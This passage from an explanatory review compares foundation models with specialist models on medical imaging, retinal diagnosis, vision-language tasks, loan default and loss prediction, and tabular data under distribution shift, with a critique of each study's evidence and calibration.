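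In the training data, 2.3% of patients had a bowel injury. At that rate, 23 of every 1,000 trauma patients would have one, and MedCLIP would detect about 21 of them and Team Oxygen nine. If all the other patients had another injured organ, MedCLIP would raise about 660 false alarms and Team Oxygen 120, or 47 extra false alarms for each extra injury detected. If none of them did, MedCLIP would raise about 14 extra false alarms for each extra injury detected. MedCLIP is therefore the better choice only if a hospital considers one missed bowel injury worse than 14 to 47 false alarms, depending on how common other organ injuries are among its patients.

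Raythatha and colleagues suggest that the foundation models could help rule out bowel injury, because more than 99% of the patients they don't flag would not have the injury. The figure for all patients is already 97.7%, so the gain is smaller than it sounds.

It also matters whether staff can tell when an error is likely. Injuries to other organs are known to trigger false alarms from MedCLIP, and a radiologist can often see these injuries on the same scan. When another organ is injured, an alarm multiplies the odds of a bowel injury by only 1.3. In an otherwise normal abdomen, it would multiply them by almost six if the model's sensitivity is the same there. A hospital could therefore discount alarms when another organ is injured and act on those in otherwise normal abdomens. Raythatha and colleagues found no comparable warning sign for the injuries that Team Oxygen missed, so staff would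 not know which of its negative results to check.

### RETFound and compact models

Much larger tests have used retinal images. RETFound, released in 2023, is a domain foundation model with 303 million parameters. Its developers pretrained it first on 1.3 million everyday photographs, then on about 900,000 photographs of the retina and 700,000 optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. The model learned by reconstructing hidden parts of each image, so the retinal images did not need to be labelled with a diagnosis. A later version, RETFound-DINOv2, starts from DINOv2, a general image model.

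*Compact vision models match domain-specific foundation models for several retinal imaging classification tasks* (Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues, 2026) compared RETFound with compact models of 27 to 29 million parameters that were pretrained only on everyday photographs. The researchers fine-tuned every model on each task, so all of them became specialists, differing in size, design and pretraining. The table gives the accuracy of the best model of each kind. Some RETFound figures come from an earlier version of the study, *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025).

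| Task | RETFound | Compact model |
|---|---|---|
| Eight categories on OCT scans | 97.3% | 98.0% |
| Diabetic swelling of the central retina, three grades | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Glaucoma, three classes | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| Diabetic retinopathy, five grades | 71.2% | 69.6% |

RETFound did best only at grading diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina's blood vessels. Neighbouring grades look alike and can differ by a few tiny bulges or bleeds, which a model is more likely to have learned to recognise from a million retinas than from photographs of dogs and cars. This knowledge could help less on the other tasks. For example, doctors grade swelling in the retina by how close bright deposits lie to its centre, and a compact model already gets the grade right 99% of the time.

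Isztl and colleagues also suggest, without support from their own figures, that RETFound helps with rare grades, since only 8% of the images show severe retinopathy. F1, which here gives every grade equal weight, was 0.700 for RETFound and 0.702 for the compact model, so RETFound's extra correct answers probably came from the common grades. On glaucoma, the pattern was reversed, and RETFound had lower accuracy but higher F1 (0.867 against 0.848).

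The 1.5-percentage-point lead on retinopathy is also less certain than one would expect from the size of the dataset. Isztl and colleagues trained each model once and reported its best validation score over 100 rounds of training. They did not test the models at another hospital or measure calibration. The retinopathy dataset also contains altered copies of its own photographs, which make it about 55% larger. If copies of the same photograph ended up in both the training and validation sets, a larger model could have scored higher by memorising them.

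### When retinal pretraining helps

The number of labels matters for images much as it does for patient records. In *Are Traditional Deep Learning Model Approaches as Effective as a Retinal-Specific Foundation Model*, Yew, Lei and colleagues (2025) compared RETFound with three models pretrained on everyday photographs. With the full training sets, RETFound performed about as well as the others. With only 100 labelled images, it was better at detecting diseases elsewhere in the body from the retina. Its AUROC for high blood pressure was 0.705, against 0.634 and 0.648 for two of the others, and its AUROC for chronic kidney disease was 0.822, against 0.778 and 0.743. For eye diseases, SwinV2, the best of the three, was comparable to RETFound even with few labels.

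Newer general image models have made the comparison less clear. *Generalist versus Specialist Vision Foundation Models for Ocular Disease and Oculomics* (Zhou, Nderitu and colleagues, 2025) found that RETFound-DINOv2 had a mean AUROC of 0.830 over ten tasks, compared with 0.816 for DINOv3, a general model pretrained on 1.7 billion images. With a tenth of the labels, DINOv3 was slightly ahead, 0.728 to 0.720. The team includes developers of RETFound, and four of the ten tasks used patients from the same London cohort that supplied RETFound-DINOv2's pretraining images. The researchers also tested the models that predict heart disease, stroke and Parkinson's disease on UK Biobank, a separate population. RETFound-DINOv2 led again, but its AUROC of 0.599 and DINOv3's 0.549 are too low for either to be much use in that population.

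In *FOCUS*, Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on ten public datasets. They kept each pretrained model fixed and fitted a simple classifier to its output, a method called linear probing. General image models averaged an AUROC of 0.828, while eye-specific models, including several versions of RETFound, averaged 0.667. The gap was widest on mobile-device photographs (0.754 against 0.592), perhaps because eye-specific models are trained mainly on images from clinic cameras.

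RETFound-DINOv2 also led under linear probing in Zhou and colleagues' tests, so that method doesn't explain the disagreement. Part of it may arise because Restrepo and colleagues averaged several eye-specific models, while Zhou and colleagues reported the strongest one separately. The training method can also change a model's score substantially. In *Comparative Analysis of General-Purpose vs. Domain-Specific Multimodal Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2026), RETFound's accuracy was 77.1% after fine-tuning but 86.8% with linear probing, a larger difference than most between models. A hospital choosing between an eye-specific model and a general one would have to test both on images from its own camera, with the training method it plans to use.

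### General and medical vision-language models

Vision-language models take in images and text. Some, like MedCLIP, score how well an image matches a written description, while others answer questions about the image. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 general and medical models on 12 datasets, mostly pairing each medical model with general ones from the same family. The medical models are domain foundation models. The newest models tested date from 2025.

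The researchers tested each model as supplied and after light adaptation, which meant linear probing for diagnosis and fine-tuning a small set of parameters for question answering. The table gives the average lead in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals where a negative number means the other side was ahead.

| Comparison | Diagnosis (AUROC) | Answering questions (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
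| Both as supplied | medical by 4 (−3 to 11) | medical by 7 (1 to 12) |
| General adapted, medical as supplied | general by 18 (5 to 31) | general by 9 (3 to 14) |
| Both adapted, unfamiliar types of image | general by 5 (−1 to 11) | general by 6 (0 to 11) |

Medical models did best when used unchanged on the types of image they had seen in pretraining. The middle row supports the claim that a hospital with labelled images can do better by adapting a general model than by using a medical one unchanged. It doesn't show that general pretraining is better, because only the general models were adapted with labels. When both kinds of model were, the general models' lead was small and, for diagnosis, could be due to chance.

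"Light" adaptation trains few parameters but can use many labels. On CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset with 223,414 training images, it raised the general models' average AUROC from 50.4%, about chance level, to 84.5%, close to the best medical model. PAPILA, a glaucoma dataset, has only 364 training images. On it, the adapted general models averaged 77.9%, compared with 81.3% for the best adapted medical model. The general model BLIP-2 scored highest, at 86.7%, but the test set has just 56 images. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of hard questions that combine images with clinical details, the small adapted general models scored below OpenAI's o3, a much larger general model from April 2025.

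The jump on CheXpert suggests that general models already extract useful features from medical images but can't connect them to the names of diseases. Restrepo and colleagues' results on retinal photographs fit this explanation. General models that match images to text averaged an AUROC of 0.549 zero-shot and 0.829 with linear probing. Zero-shot scores also depended on the wording of the labels, as they do for LLMs. Rephrasing them cut the AUROC of MedSigLIP, a medical model, from 0.582 to 0.373.

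Among models that answer questions, medical training improved both ranking and calibration. MedGemma-27B had an AUROC of 0.777 and a calibration error of 0.19, compared with 0.648 and 0.57 for Gemma-3-27B, a general model of the same size. Further fine-tuning on retinal photographs lowered calibration error by an average of 0.04 on the same dataset and 0.02 on others, but barely changed AUROC.

Zhong and colleagues did not measure calibration, sensitivity or specificity, so readers can't tell from their averages whether any model had an error pattern like MedCLIP's on the trauma scans. An average over several diseases can also hide poor performance on one of them. In Restrepo and colleagues' tests, medical models that answer questions matched the best group at detecting diabetic retinopathy, with an AUROC of 0.868. On glaucoma they scored only 0.656, while general image models with linear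 probing reached 0.742.

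## Loan default and loss

Lenders, like hospitals, keep most of their records in tables. On patient tables, established specialist methods and tabular foundation models ranked cases about equally well. But a lender also uses the predicted probability of default to price each loan and set its reserves, so a model that ranks borrowers well can still lose it money if its probabilities are wrong.

### What a lender has to predict

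The probability of default (PD) is the chance that a borrower will fail to repay as agreed within a fixed period. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the debt that the lender doesn't recover if that happens. Multiplying both by the amount owed at that point, the exposure at default (EAD), gives the expected loss:

$$\text{expected loss}=\mathrm{PD}\times\mathrm{LGD}\times\mathrm{EAD}$$

On a $10,000 loan with a 5% probability of default and a 60% loss given default, the expected loss is $300, and the interest has to cover it. If the true probability of default is 7%, the expected loss is $420. The lender then falls short by an average of $120 per loan, even if its model ranks all borrowers correctly.

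A bank that approves the safest 70% of applicants and charges them all the same rate only needs to rank applicants by risk. Individual interest rates, reserves for future losses and capital requirements depend on the predicted probabilities of default. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit models, therefore advises lenders to calibrate a model before they deploy it.

### How a tabular foundation model reaches a prediction

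Gradient-boosted trees learn to predict default only from the lender's own loans. TabPFN-3, a tabular foundation model from May 2026, also uses what it learned in pretraining on artificial tables.

During pretraining, a program draws a random rule for generating data, such as a set of cause-and-effect links between a table's columns. It generates a table from that rule and hides the labels of some rows. The network predicts the hidden labels from the labelled rows, and training adjusts its parameters to improve the log score of these predictions. This repeats over a very large number of tables, each with its own rule.

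As in the training of gpt-oss-120b on clinical questions, the log score is highest on average when the stated probability is the true one. The network doesn't know which rule produced the table. Its best answer is therefore an average over all the rules that might have done so, with more weight on those that fit the labelled rows. Statisticians call this the Bayesian posterior prediction:

$$q_\theta(y_*\mid x_*,D)\;\approx\;p(y_*\mid x_*,D)=\int p(y_*\mid x_*,\phi)\,p(\phi\mid D)\,d\phi$$

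Here $D$ is the set of labelled rows, $x_*$ is the new row, $y_*$ is its unknown label, $\phi$ is a rule, and $q_\theta$ is the network's output. The weight $p(\phi\mid D)$ depends on how well the rule fits the labelled rows and how common it was in pretraining.

Suppose pretraining contained only two rules, which were equally common. Under one, heavily indebted borrowers default 30% of the time, and under the other, 10%. If three of ten such borrowers in a lender's records defaulted, the 30% rule was about 4.6 times as likely to produce that result as the 10% rule. The 30% rule therefore gets a weight of 82%, and the prediction for the next such borrower is 0.82 × 30% + 0.18 × 10%, or about 26%.

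The lender supplies its labelled loans and its new applications together. TabPFN-3 compresses each row into a list of numbers, compares the new rows with the labelled ones, and returns the probabilities in a single pass. Pretraining lets it output an approximation of the integral without computing it.

The approximation is good and the probabilities are calibrated only if the lender's data resemble the artificial tables. Loss data may not resemble them, because lenders recover almost everything on many defaulted loans and almost nothing on others.

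### The credit benchmark

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 default datasets of 1,000 to 532,428 loans, and 27 methods on seven loss datasets of 594 to 58,862 loans. The researchers split each dataset at random into five parts and predicted each part from the other four. They ran the foundation models with default settings and tuned the methods that allow tuning, including CatBoost.

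The measure for losses is R-squared, the share of the variation in losses that the predictions account for. The last row compares the actual default rate with the mean prediction, so a positive number means the model predicted too few defaults.

| | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | Logistic or linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, AUROC | 0.764 | 0.760 | 0.750 | 0.715 |
| Default, Brier score | 0.125 | 0.127 | 0.133 | 0.144 |
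| Loss, R-squared | 0.537 | 0.530 | 0.487 | 0.343 |
| Default rate, actual minus predicted (points) | +1.42 | +0.68 | −1.27 | +0.08 |

TabPFN-3 had the best average AUROC and R-squared of all the methods. It beat CatBoost on 13 of the 14 default datasets and six of the seven loss datasets. Its lead on default is small, though. Baesens and colleagues estimate a 57% probability that TabPFN-3 beats CatBoost by more than 0.01 AUROC and a 43% probability that the two are within 0.01 of each other, which they count as no practical difference.

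The results are still better than those in medicine, where TabPFN 2.5 led on only two of Shaktah and colleagues' twelve outcomes. Shaktah and colleagues used a harder test, comparing it with the best of twelve methods, but that can't be the whole explanation. In the credit benchmark, one of the nine foundation models had the highest AUROC in 57 of the 70 default tests, against 24 other methods. The newer version of TabPFN may account for some of the difference.

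Older or differently trained foundation models did much worse. The original TabPFN scored 0.703 on default, below logistic regression, and Mitra ranked last of 27 methods on loss, with an R-squared of 0.166. A lender should therefore choose a tabular foundation model based on its own results, not the category's.

The lead on loss is less secure than it may look from the averages. In tables with more than 99 columns, Baesens and colleagues replaced the columns with at most 99 weighted combinations of them. This step probably hurts CatBoost more than it hurts a neural network, because CatBoost's decision trees split on one column at a time. TabPFN-3's largest relative gain, 49.5%, came from a dataset with 256 columns and only 594 loans. Across the seven datasets, its median gain in R-squared was 0.026, about half the mean of 0.049.

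### Small portfolios and rare defaults

Baesens and colleagues shrank large datasets in small steps to see how the models perform with few loans. In a separate experiment, they deleted defaulted loans from six datasets until the default rate fell from 15% to 0.25%. They ran all methods, including CatBoost, with default settings.

| Test | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic or linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
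| Default, 750 loans (AUROC) | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| Default, 30,000 loans (AUROC) | 0.763 | 0.754 | – |
| Loss, 130 loans (R-squared) | 0.449 | 0.325 | 0.169 |
| Loss, 4,600 loans (R-squared) | 0.576 | 0.550 | – |
| Default rate of 15% (AUROC) | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| Default rate of 0.25% (AUROC) | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost shrinks as the number of loans grows, and it widens as defaults become rarer. At full size, CatBoost won on only two datasets, both large, with 307,511 loans for default and 58,862 for loss. This matches the theory that pretraining matters less once the lender's own records are informative.

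These experiments imitate small and low-default portfolios but don't include any real ones. A bank's loans to large companies rarely default, and deleting random defaults from consumer loans can't reproduce the reasons why. The smallest of the six datasets also has only about 59 defaults left at the lowest default rate, or 12 in each test part, so the size of the gap at that rate is uncertain. TabPFN-3's lead is more certain, because it led at every default rate tested.

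### Too few predicted defaults

TabPFN-3's mean predicted default rate was below the actual rate in all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points. For 10,000 loans at the datasets' average default rate of 22.1%, a lender relying on these predictions would expect 2,068 defaults and get 2,210, about 142 more. If each default costs $5,000, the lender would have set aside $710,000 too little.

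A change in the borrowers can't explain this, because random splitting gives the labelled and test loans nearly the same default rate. Logistic regression trained on the same loans missed by only 0.08 points.

That accuracy is weak evidence that logistic regression estimates risk well. Its standard fitting procedure makes the mean prediction equal to the default rate in the training loans, so the mean prediction will also be close to the default rate in a random test sample. A model that gave every borrower the average rate would do equally well on this measure. Baesens and colleagues did not publish calibration by level of risk.

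The Brier score hides the shortfall too, and TabPFN-3 had the best Brier score of all 33 methods. If the predictions $p$ are too low by $d$ on average, adding $d$ to each of them changes the score as follows:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-p-d)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)^2\big]-d^2$$

With $d=0.0142$, the improvement is only 0.0002, compared with TabPFN-3's lead of 0.019 over logistic regression. An error of size $d$ hardly matters for one borrower, but it matters for a portfolio because errors in the same direction add up, while random ones mostly cancel.

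TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on every dataset, so a lender that adopts it can at least anticipate the direction of the error. CatBoost's average error was almost as large, at 1.27 points too high, but it predicted too many defaults on some datasets and too few on others. TabICLv2 usually predicted slightly too few, but on one set of vehicle loans it predicted 4.38 points too many. A lender that overestimates defaults may hold unnecessary reserves or overcharge good borrowers, while one that underestimates them is left with too little money set aside to cover its losses.

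Mean loss predictions were closer, with average errors between 0.01 and 0.58 points for the same four methods. On one small private dataset, though, TabPFN-3's mean prediction was 2.9 points too low and CatBoost's was 3.7 points too low.

### What recalibration can repair

To correct the overall level, a lender can fit Platt scaling, a common recalibration method, to past loans that the model has not seen. It uses two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to convert each probability $p$ into a new one $p'$:

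$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A higher $a$ raises every probability, while $b$ widens or narrows the spread between them. With $b$ at 1, an $a$ of about 0.11 would remove a shortfall like TabPFN-3's, turning a prediction of 5% into 5.6% and one of 20% into 21.8%.

The correction can be much larger. In *CredWise*, Tiwari (2026) trained XGBoost on loans that the American platform Lending Club issued from 2007 to 2016. The training gave extra weight to defaults, which raises the raw probabilities. On loans from 2018, the model's Brier score was 0.216, far worse than the 0.133 from predicting the actual default rate for every borrower. Recalibration cut the Brier score to 0.127 and the calibration error from 0.286 to 0.059. The AUROC was 0.71.

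The remaining error may come from a drop in the default rate, from 23.1% for loans issued in 2017 to 15.8% for those issued in 2018. A curve fitted to earlier loans can't account for such a change. Part of the drop may be artificial, because Tiwari could count a 2018 loan only if the borrower had repaid it or defaulted by the time the data ended.

Recalibration also can't separate borrowers who have the same score. Suppose a model gives a PD of 5% to equal numbers of self-employed borrowers and employees, but the self-employed default 7% of the time and the employees 3%. The average is right, so recalibration leaves the score unchanged, and the lender undercharges the self-employed and overcharges the employees.

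Lenders also usually see repayment only on accounts they opened, as Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. A curve fitted to those accounts may be wrong for the kinds of applicant the lender used to reject.

Small portfolios may not have enough defaults to estimate the correction. In 1,000 loans with a default rate of 22%, the observed rate has a standard error of 1.3 points, so a lender could barely distinguish TabPFN-3's average shortfall from chance. At a default rate of 0.25%, 1,000 loans would contain two or three defaults. TabPFN-3's probabilities are therefore hardest to check on the portfolios where its ranking advantage is largest.

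The benchmark also doesn't show how the models would perform in a recession. Random cross-validation puts loans from good and bad years into both the labelled rows and the test rows, so each model is tested under conditions already represented in its labelled data. In a downturn many borrowers default together, and the shortfall for any of these models could be far more than 1.42 points. Measuring it would require testing the models on loans made after the labelled ones.

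### Asking a language model about a borrower

A prompted language model can rank applicants without any labelled loans. *JevRisk* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Jev, a typed decision model, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small general-purpose LLM. Ordinary code first computes warning signs, such as late instalments, and writes a short case file. The model then gives the probability of "yes" to two questions. The first is whether the applicant's occupation makes repayment difficulties likely. The second, in its basic form, is whether this applicant will have them. JevRisk multiplies the two probabilities.

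Two applicants to the consumer lender Home Credit each had one warning sign, a late instalment, so a count of warning signs would have ranked them equally. One was a 53-year-old labourer with a year in the job, and the other was a 35-year-old state employee with 13 years of service. The score from Jev's answers was 0.187 for the labourer and 0.010 for the state employee. Only the labourer later had payment difficulties.

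Yang and colleagues tested the method on 4,000 applicants from each of two lenders and compared it with models trained on random samples of labelled loans. The table gives AUROCs.

| Method | Labelled loans | Home Credit | Lending Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| JevRisk with Jev | none | 0.628 | 0.651 |
| JevRisk with Qwen3.5-9B | none | 0.617 | 0.605 |
| Logistic regression | 300 | 0.587 | 0.594 |
| Logistic regression | 1,000 | 0.640 | 0.629 |
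| Logistic regression | 3,000 | 0.673 | 0.653 |
| TabPFN (version 2) | 1,000 | 0.628 | 0.630 |
| TabPFN (version 2) | 3,000 | 0.664 | 0.656 |

With 300 labelled loans, the trained models were clearly worse than Jev. They caught up at around 1,000 loans on Home Credit and 3,000 on Lending Club, compared with about 50 patients in Bigan and Dufour's medical tests. Default was hard to predict from these inputs, partly because the researchers withheld existing credit scores from every method. Defaults are also uncommon, so only about 80 of 1,000 random Home Credit applicants default.

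An established lender has far more than 3,000 past loans, so the method is mainly of interest for a new product or market. Even there, multiplying the two answers gives only a score for ranking applicants, and the test samples were half defaulters, compared with 8% of Home Credit's applicants. To set prices, the lender would still have to collect labelled loans and use them to convert the score into a PD. It would also have to check for discrimination, because the score relies heavily on occupation and Yang and colleagues did not test its effect on protected groups.

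Older general LLMs also trailed a fully trained specialist. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), Gemma-2-9B scored 0.67 zero-shot on Lending Club loans, while LightGBM, another gradient-boosted method, scored 0.73. Averaging the two models' predictions gave 0.70, which was worse than LightGBM alone.

### Models pretrained on transactions

Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, built a domain foundation model called nuFormer from its customers' transactions. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes nuFormer and compares it with the LightGBM model the bank was using.

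nuFormer converts each transaction into about 14 tokens for its direction, size, date and description. In pretraining it learns to predict the next token in a customer's history. The bank then fine-tunes it together with a second network that reads 291 conventional columns, such as credit-bureau scores. The target is whether a customer will be 65 days late on a payment six months later.

In relative terms, nuFormer's AUROC was 1.25% higher than LightGBM's on customers from a later period than the training data. If LightGBM had scored 0.75, for example, nuFormer would have scored about 0.759. The bank calls this three times the usual gain from a successful new model, and the lead held over a further six months of data. The bank now uses nuFormer for more than 100 million customers. Braithwaite and colleagues report no calibration results, so we can't tell from this comparison whether nuFormer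 also improves loan pricing or reserves.

In a smaller experiment, removing the old columns lowered AUROC by 2.83%, while removing the transactions lowered it by only 0.96%. General language pretraining did not help. Versions built on Qwen3, a general LLM, scored about 0.4% lower and took roughly four to nine times as long to train. This was partly because they used more tokens per transaction and so processed fewer transactions.

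Transaction histories can also leak information about the future into the training data. The bank found through automatic checks that the timestamps of past transactions changed when customers repaid certain instalment purchases early. A model trained on the altered records would look more accurate in testing than it would be in use.

Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *VRLLM*, compared several kinds of general model on one task at the payments company Visa. The company discloses only that the models predict a rare yes-or-no outcome of a payment, so the results may not carry over to loans. The table shows the share of positive cases that each kind caught at the false-alarm rate Visa chose.

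| Model | Cases caught |
|---|---|
| Leading LLMs, zero-shot | 0.0% |
| Four tabular foundation models, given 800,000 labelled payments | 3.2–6.1% |
| XGBoost and LightGBM | 6.5–8.1% |
| Visa's own specialist model | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on billions of payments | 38.3% |
| The last two combined | 45.9% |

The tabular foundation models could fit only a small fraction of the labelled payments into memory, which removed the advantage they have on small tables. The tree methods were also at a disadvantage, because they received merchants as code numbers while Llama could read the names. Llama is a specialist too after fine-tuning, and it barely beat the model that Visa already had. Combining the two models produced a much larger gain, so they evidently miss different cases, as Gemini and CatBoost did with returning emergency patients at Weill Cornell.

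## Tabular predictions when the data change after training

Baesens and colleagues split their loans at random, so the test loans on which TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost came from the same years and lenders as its labelled rows. In practice, a lender will use the model on next year's applicants, and a hospital may want to use such a model on patients from a site with no labelled data. Tabular foundation models lose their lead in some of these settings.

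### Three ways to split a table

Developers estimate how accurate a model will be by testing it on labelled rows they hid from it. Which rows they should hide depends on the prediction task. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduced the BeyondArena benchmark, gives the example of two people with the same table of transactions, some of them fraudulent.

An investigator looking for past fraud checks transactions from the same period as the labelled ones, so a random split imitates the job well. A temporal split, in which every test transaction is later than every training transaction, would make the model look worse at that job than it is. An engineer who wants to block fraud as it happens needs the temporal split. With a random split, the engineer's model could learn a new scam from Thursday's transactions and be tested on Wednesday's, which would overstate how well it catches new scams.

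A grouped split puts all the rows from each customer, hospital or country in either the training data or the test data. It suits a bank about to open in a new country, or a hospital buying a model trained elsewhere.

The wrong split can change which model looks best. BeyondArena split two grouped datasets at random instead of by group. On one, which describes the shapes of molecules, nearly every model's error fell to zero. The ranking of the models also changed, with roughly a fifth to a quarter of the pairwise comparisons reversed.

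### What BeyondArena found

The researchers examined 1,128 datasets and kept 142. Most of the rejected datasets were duplicates, did not represent a real application, or did not come from a prediction task. Of the 142 kept, 103 require a random split, 21 a temporal split and 18 a grouped split.

The researchers tested eleven models. Three were tabular foundation models, which they ran as supplied. The other eight were specialists trained on each dataset: a linear model, five tree methods, and two neural networks, RealMLP and TabM. They tuned each specialist and combined its best versions.

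They summarised the results as Elo ratings, which chess players also use. A rating depends on how often a model beats the others, and here an untuned XGBoost has a rating of 1000. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of $\Delta$ points corresponds to this chance of winning on a given dataset:

$$P(\text{win})=\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

| Method | Elo | Average gap to the best method's error | Training time per 1,000 rows |
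|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1283 | 10.3% | 1,317 s |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 1224 | 9.6% | 25 s |
| CatBoost | 1208 | 12.4% | 426 s |
| TabICLv2 | 1205 | 9.8% | 11 s |
| LightGBM | 1188 | 12.7% | 163 s |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1138 | 14.6% | 271 s |

RealMLP leads TabPFN-2.6 by 59 points, which corresponds to a 58% chance of beating it. TabPFN-2.6's 16-point lead over CatBoost is well within the margin of error and corresponds to only a 52% chance.

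The overall ratings combine results that differ greatly by dataset size. On the 120 datasets with up to 100,000 training rows, the foundation models largely caught up with the specialists. TabPFN-2.6 can't handle more rows than that, so the researchers gave it the score of an untuned random forest on the other 22. TabICLv2 and the newer TabPFN-3 did run on those large datasets but fell far behind the specialists. Across all 142 datasets, foundation models were significantly better than the best specialist on half, level with it on another fifth, and clearly worse on the remaining 42.

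Four of the yes-or-no tasks show the pattern, with results given as AUROCs. On the three largest datasets, TabICLv2 was the only foundation model with its own result.

| Task | Split | Rows | Best foundation model | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad purchases at used-car auctions | temporal | 72,983 | 0.772 | 0.770 |
| Shoppers' response to offers | temporal | 160,057 | 0.632 | 0.652 |
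| Default by American Express customers | grouped | 1,249,605 | 0.937 | 0.946 |
| Sepsis | grouped | 1,228,686 | 0.799 | 0.822 |

Both grouped tasks here are also very large, so the table doesn't separate the effects of size and grouping on the foundation model. To separate them, the researchers used a regression that predicts the best foundation model's rank among 28 entries from the dataset's properties. More than 100,000 training rows worsened its rank by 8.0 places, and a grouped split worsened it by 5.9. A temporal split worsened it by only 0.2 places, although the uncertainty ranges from a gain of 2.8 places to a loss of 3.1. Temporal data look harder for foundation models in a simple comparison because 57% of the temporal datasets are large, compared with 8% of the rest.

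A lender with 50,000 past loans therefore has little reason to reject a tabular foundation model just because it will predict future loans. A company that has data from a few hospitals and wants to sell to others has more reason to hesitate, since the penalty for grouped splits was almost as large (5.6 places) among datasets of up to 100,000 rows. It is unclear which specialist the company should use instead. RealMLP ranked first on grouped data, but with only 18 such datasets, 18 of the 351 pairwise differences between methods were significant.

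BeyondArena also evaluated the models' probabilities on tasks with more than two classes, using log loss (the negative of the log score) before and after recalibrating the saved predictions. Nine of the eleven models improved after recalibration, the tree methods by a lot. Only TabPFN-2.6 and RealMLP did worse, which suggests that their probabilities needed little correction. Assuming the same for default or death would be risky, because BeyondArena scored yes-or-no outcomes only by AUROC, and TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on every dataset in the credit benchmark.

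Four of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which makes TabPFN, and one helped develop both RealMLP and TabICLv2. The finding that TabPFN loses on large and grouped data goes against Prior Labs' interest, so it is more credible than a favourable result would be.

### Why an unseen hospital is hard

A tabular foundation model makes its prediction by averaging over the rules that could have produced the labelled rows. In pretraining, the labelled rows and the hidden ones always come from the same rule, and their order carries no information. Statisticians call such rows exchangeable. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, point out that this design builds in the assumption that new rows follow the same distribution as the labelled ones. (A PFN, or prior-fitted network, is the kind of model to which TabPFN and TabICL belong.)

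Patients in different hospitals are not exchangeable. Suppose that four hospitals each supply 2,500 patients with the same symptoms, and that 5%, 7%, 9% and 11% of them die. If the same risk applied to all 10,000 patients, the estimate would be 8% with a standard error of only 0.3 percentage points. But for predicting the rate at a fifth hospital, the data amount to only four observations, one per hospital. Those four rates have a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so the fifth could easily be 5% or 11%.

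A correct calculation would give the fifth hospital a rule of its own, $\phi_5$:

$$p(y_*\mid x_*,D)=\int p(y_*\mid x_*,\phi_5)\,p(\phi_5\mid D)\,d\phi_5$$

The labelled rows $D$ come from the other hospitals, so they are informative about $\phi_5$ only to the extent that hospitals are similar. A model pretrained on tables that each follow a single rule has not been trained to estimate that similarity.

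Patients unlike any in the labelled rows cause a further problem. The network builds its prediction from a weighted average of the labelled rows, giving the most similar rows the largest weights. If no row is similar, the weights become more even, and the predictions for all such patients move towards the same answer. The proof covers only networks with a single averaging layer. TabPFN and TabICL have many, so Nguyen and colleagues treat this effect as a hypothesis about how these models fail.

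None of this fully explains why specialists did better on grouped data, because gradient-boosted trees also pool the rows from all hospitals. Tuning is probably part of the reason. BeyondArena chose the specialists' settings by testing them on groups held out from the training data, which favours settings that carry over to new groups. When tuned on random splits instead, LightGBM and the linear model did clearly worse on temporal and grouped data. The foundation models had no tuning or fine-tuning. BeyondArena's standard way of preparing grouped tables also hurt TabPFN-2.6, which did substantially better without it.

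Developers could instead pretrain a model on tables whose rule changes, as Drift-Resilient TabPFN does with rules that change over time. When Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 14 datasets with various distribution shifts, every shift that harmed the ordinary model also harmed this one. It also did measurably worse than the ordinary model on three image datasets, though these don't involve the gradual change over time it was designed for.

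### How much accuracy the models lose

In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance drops when the data shift. They tested nine models, including TabPFN-3, TabICLv2 and Google's TabFM, on three datasets from TableShift, a collection of tables with known distribution shifts. Each model received labelled rows from the original distribution, then predicted cases from both the original and shifted distributions.

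| Prediction | What differs in the shifted data | Labelled rows | Familiar test cases | Shifted test cases | Loss of AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood lead in a child | household poverty | 11,807 | 1,476 | 11,466 | largest |
| Repayment of a home-equity credit line | share who repay | 2,220 | 278 | 6,914 | intermediate |
| Voting in a US presidential election | Southern states instead of the rest | 37,548 | 4,694 | 23,103 | smallest |

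The losses ranged from 0.003 to 0.060. The largest is greater than most differences between good models on medical and credit data. Loza and colleagues' comparison of pretraining methods includes a few slight gains, although they write that every model got worse on every dataset. They didn't test gradient-boosted trees, so the study can't show whether specialists would have lost less. TabFM and another model, LimiX, needed too much memory to run on the voting data, and LimiX and Mitra could use only some of the labelled rows in the blood-lead data.

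Models that did better on familiar cases generally did better on shifted ones too, as earlier work had found for traditional methods. TabICL and TabICLv2 were exceptions on the home-equity data, where their results were middling on familiar cases but the best on shifted ones. How much accuracy a model lost depended mainly on the dataset. A buyer can therefore use familiar data to choose between models, but not to predict how much accuracy the chosen one will lose.

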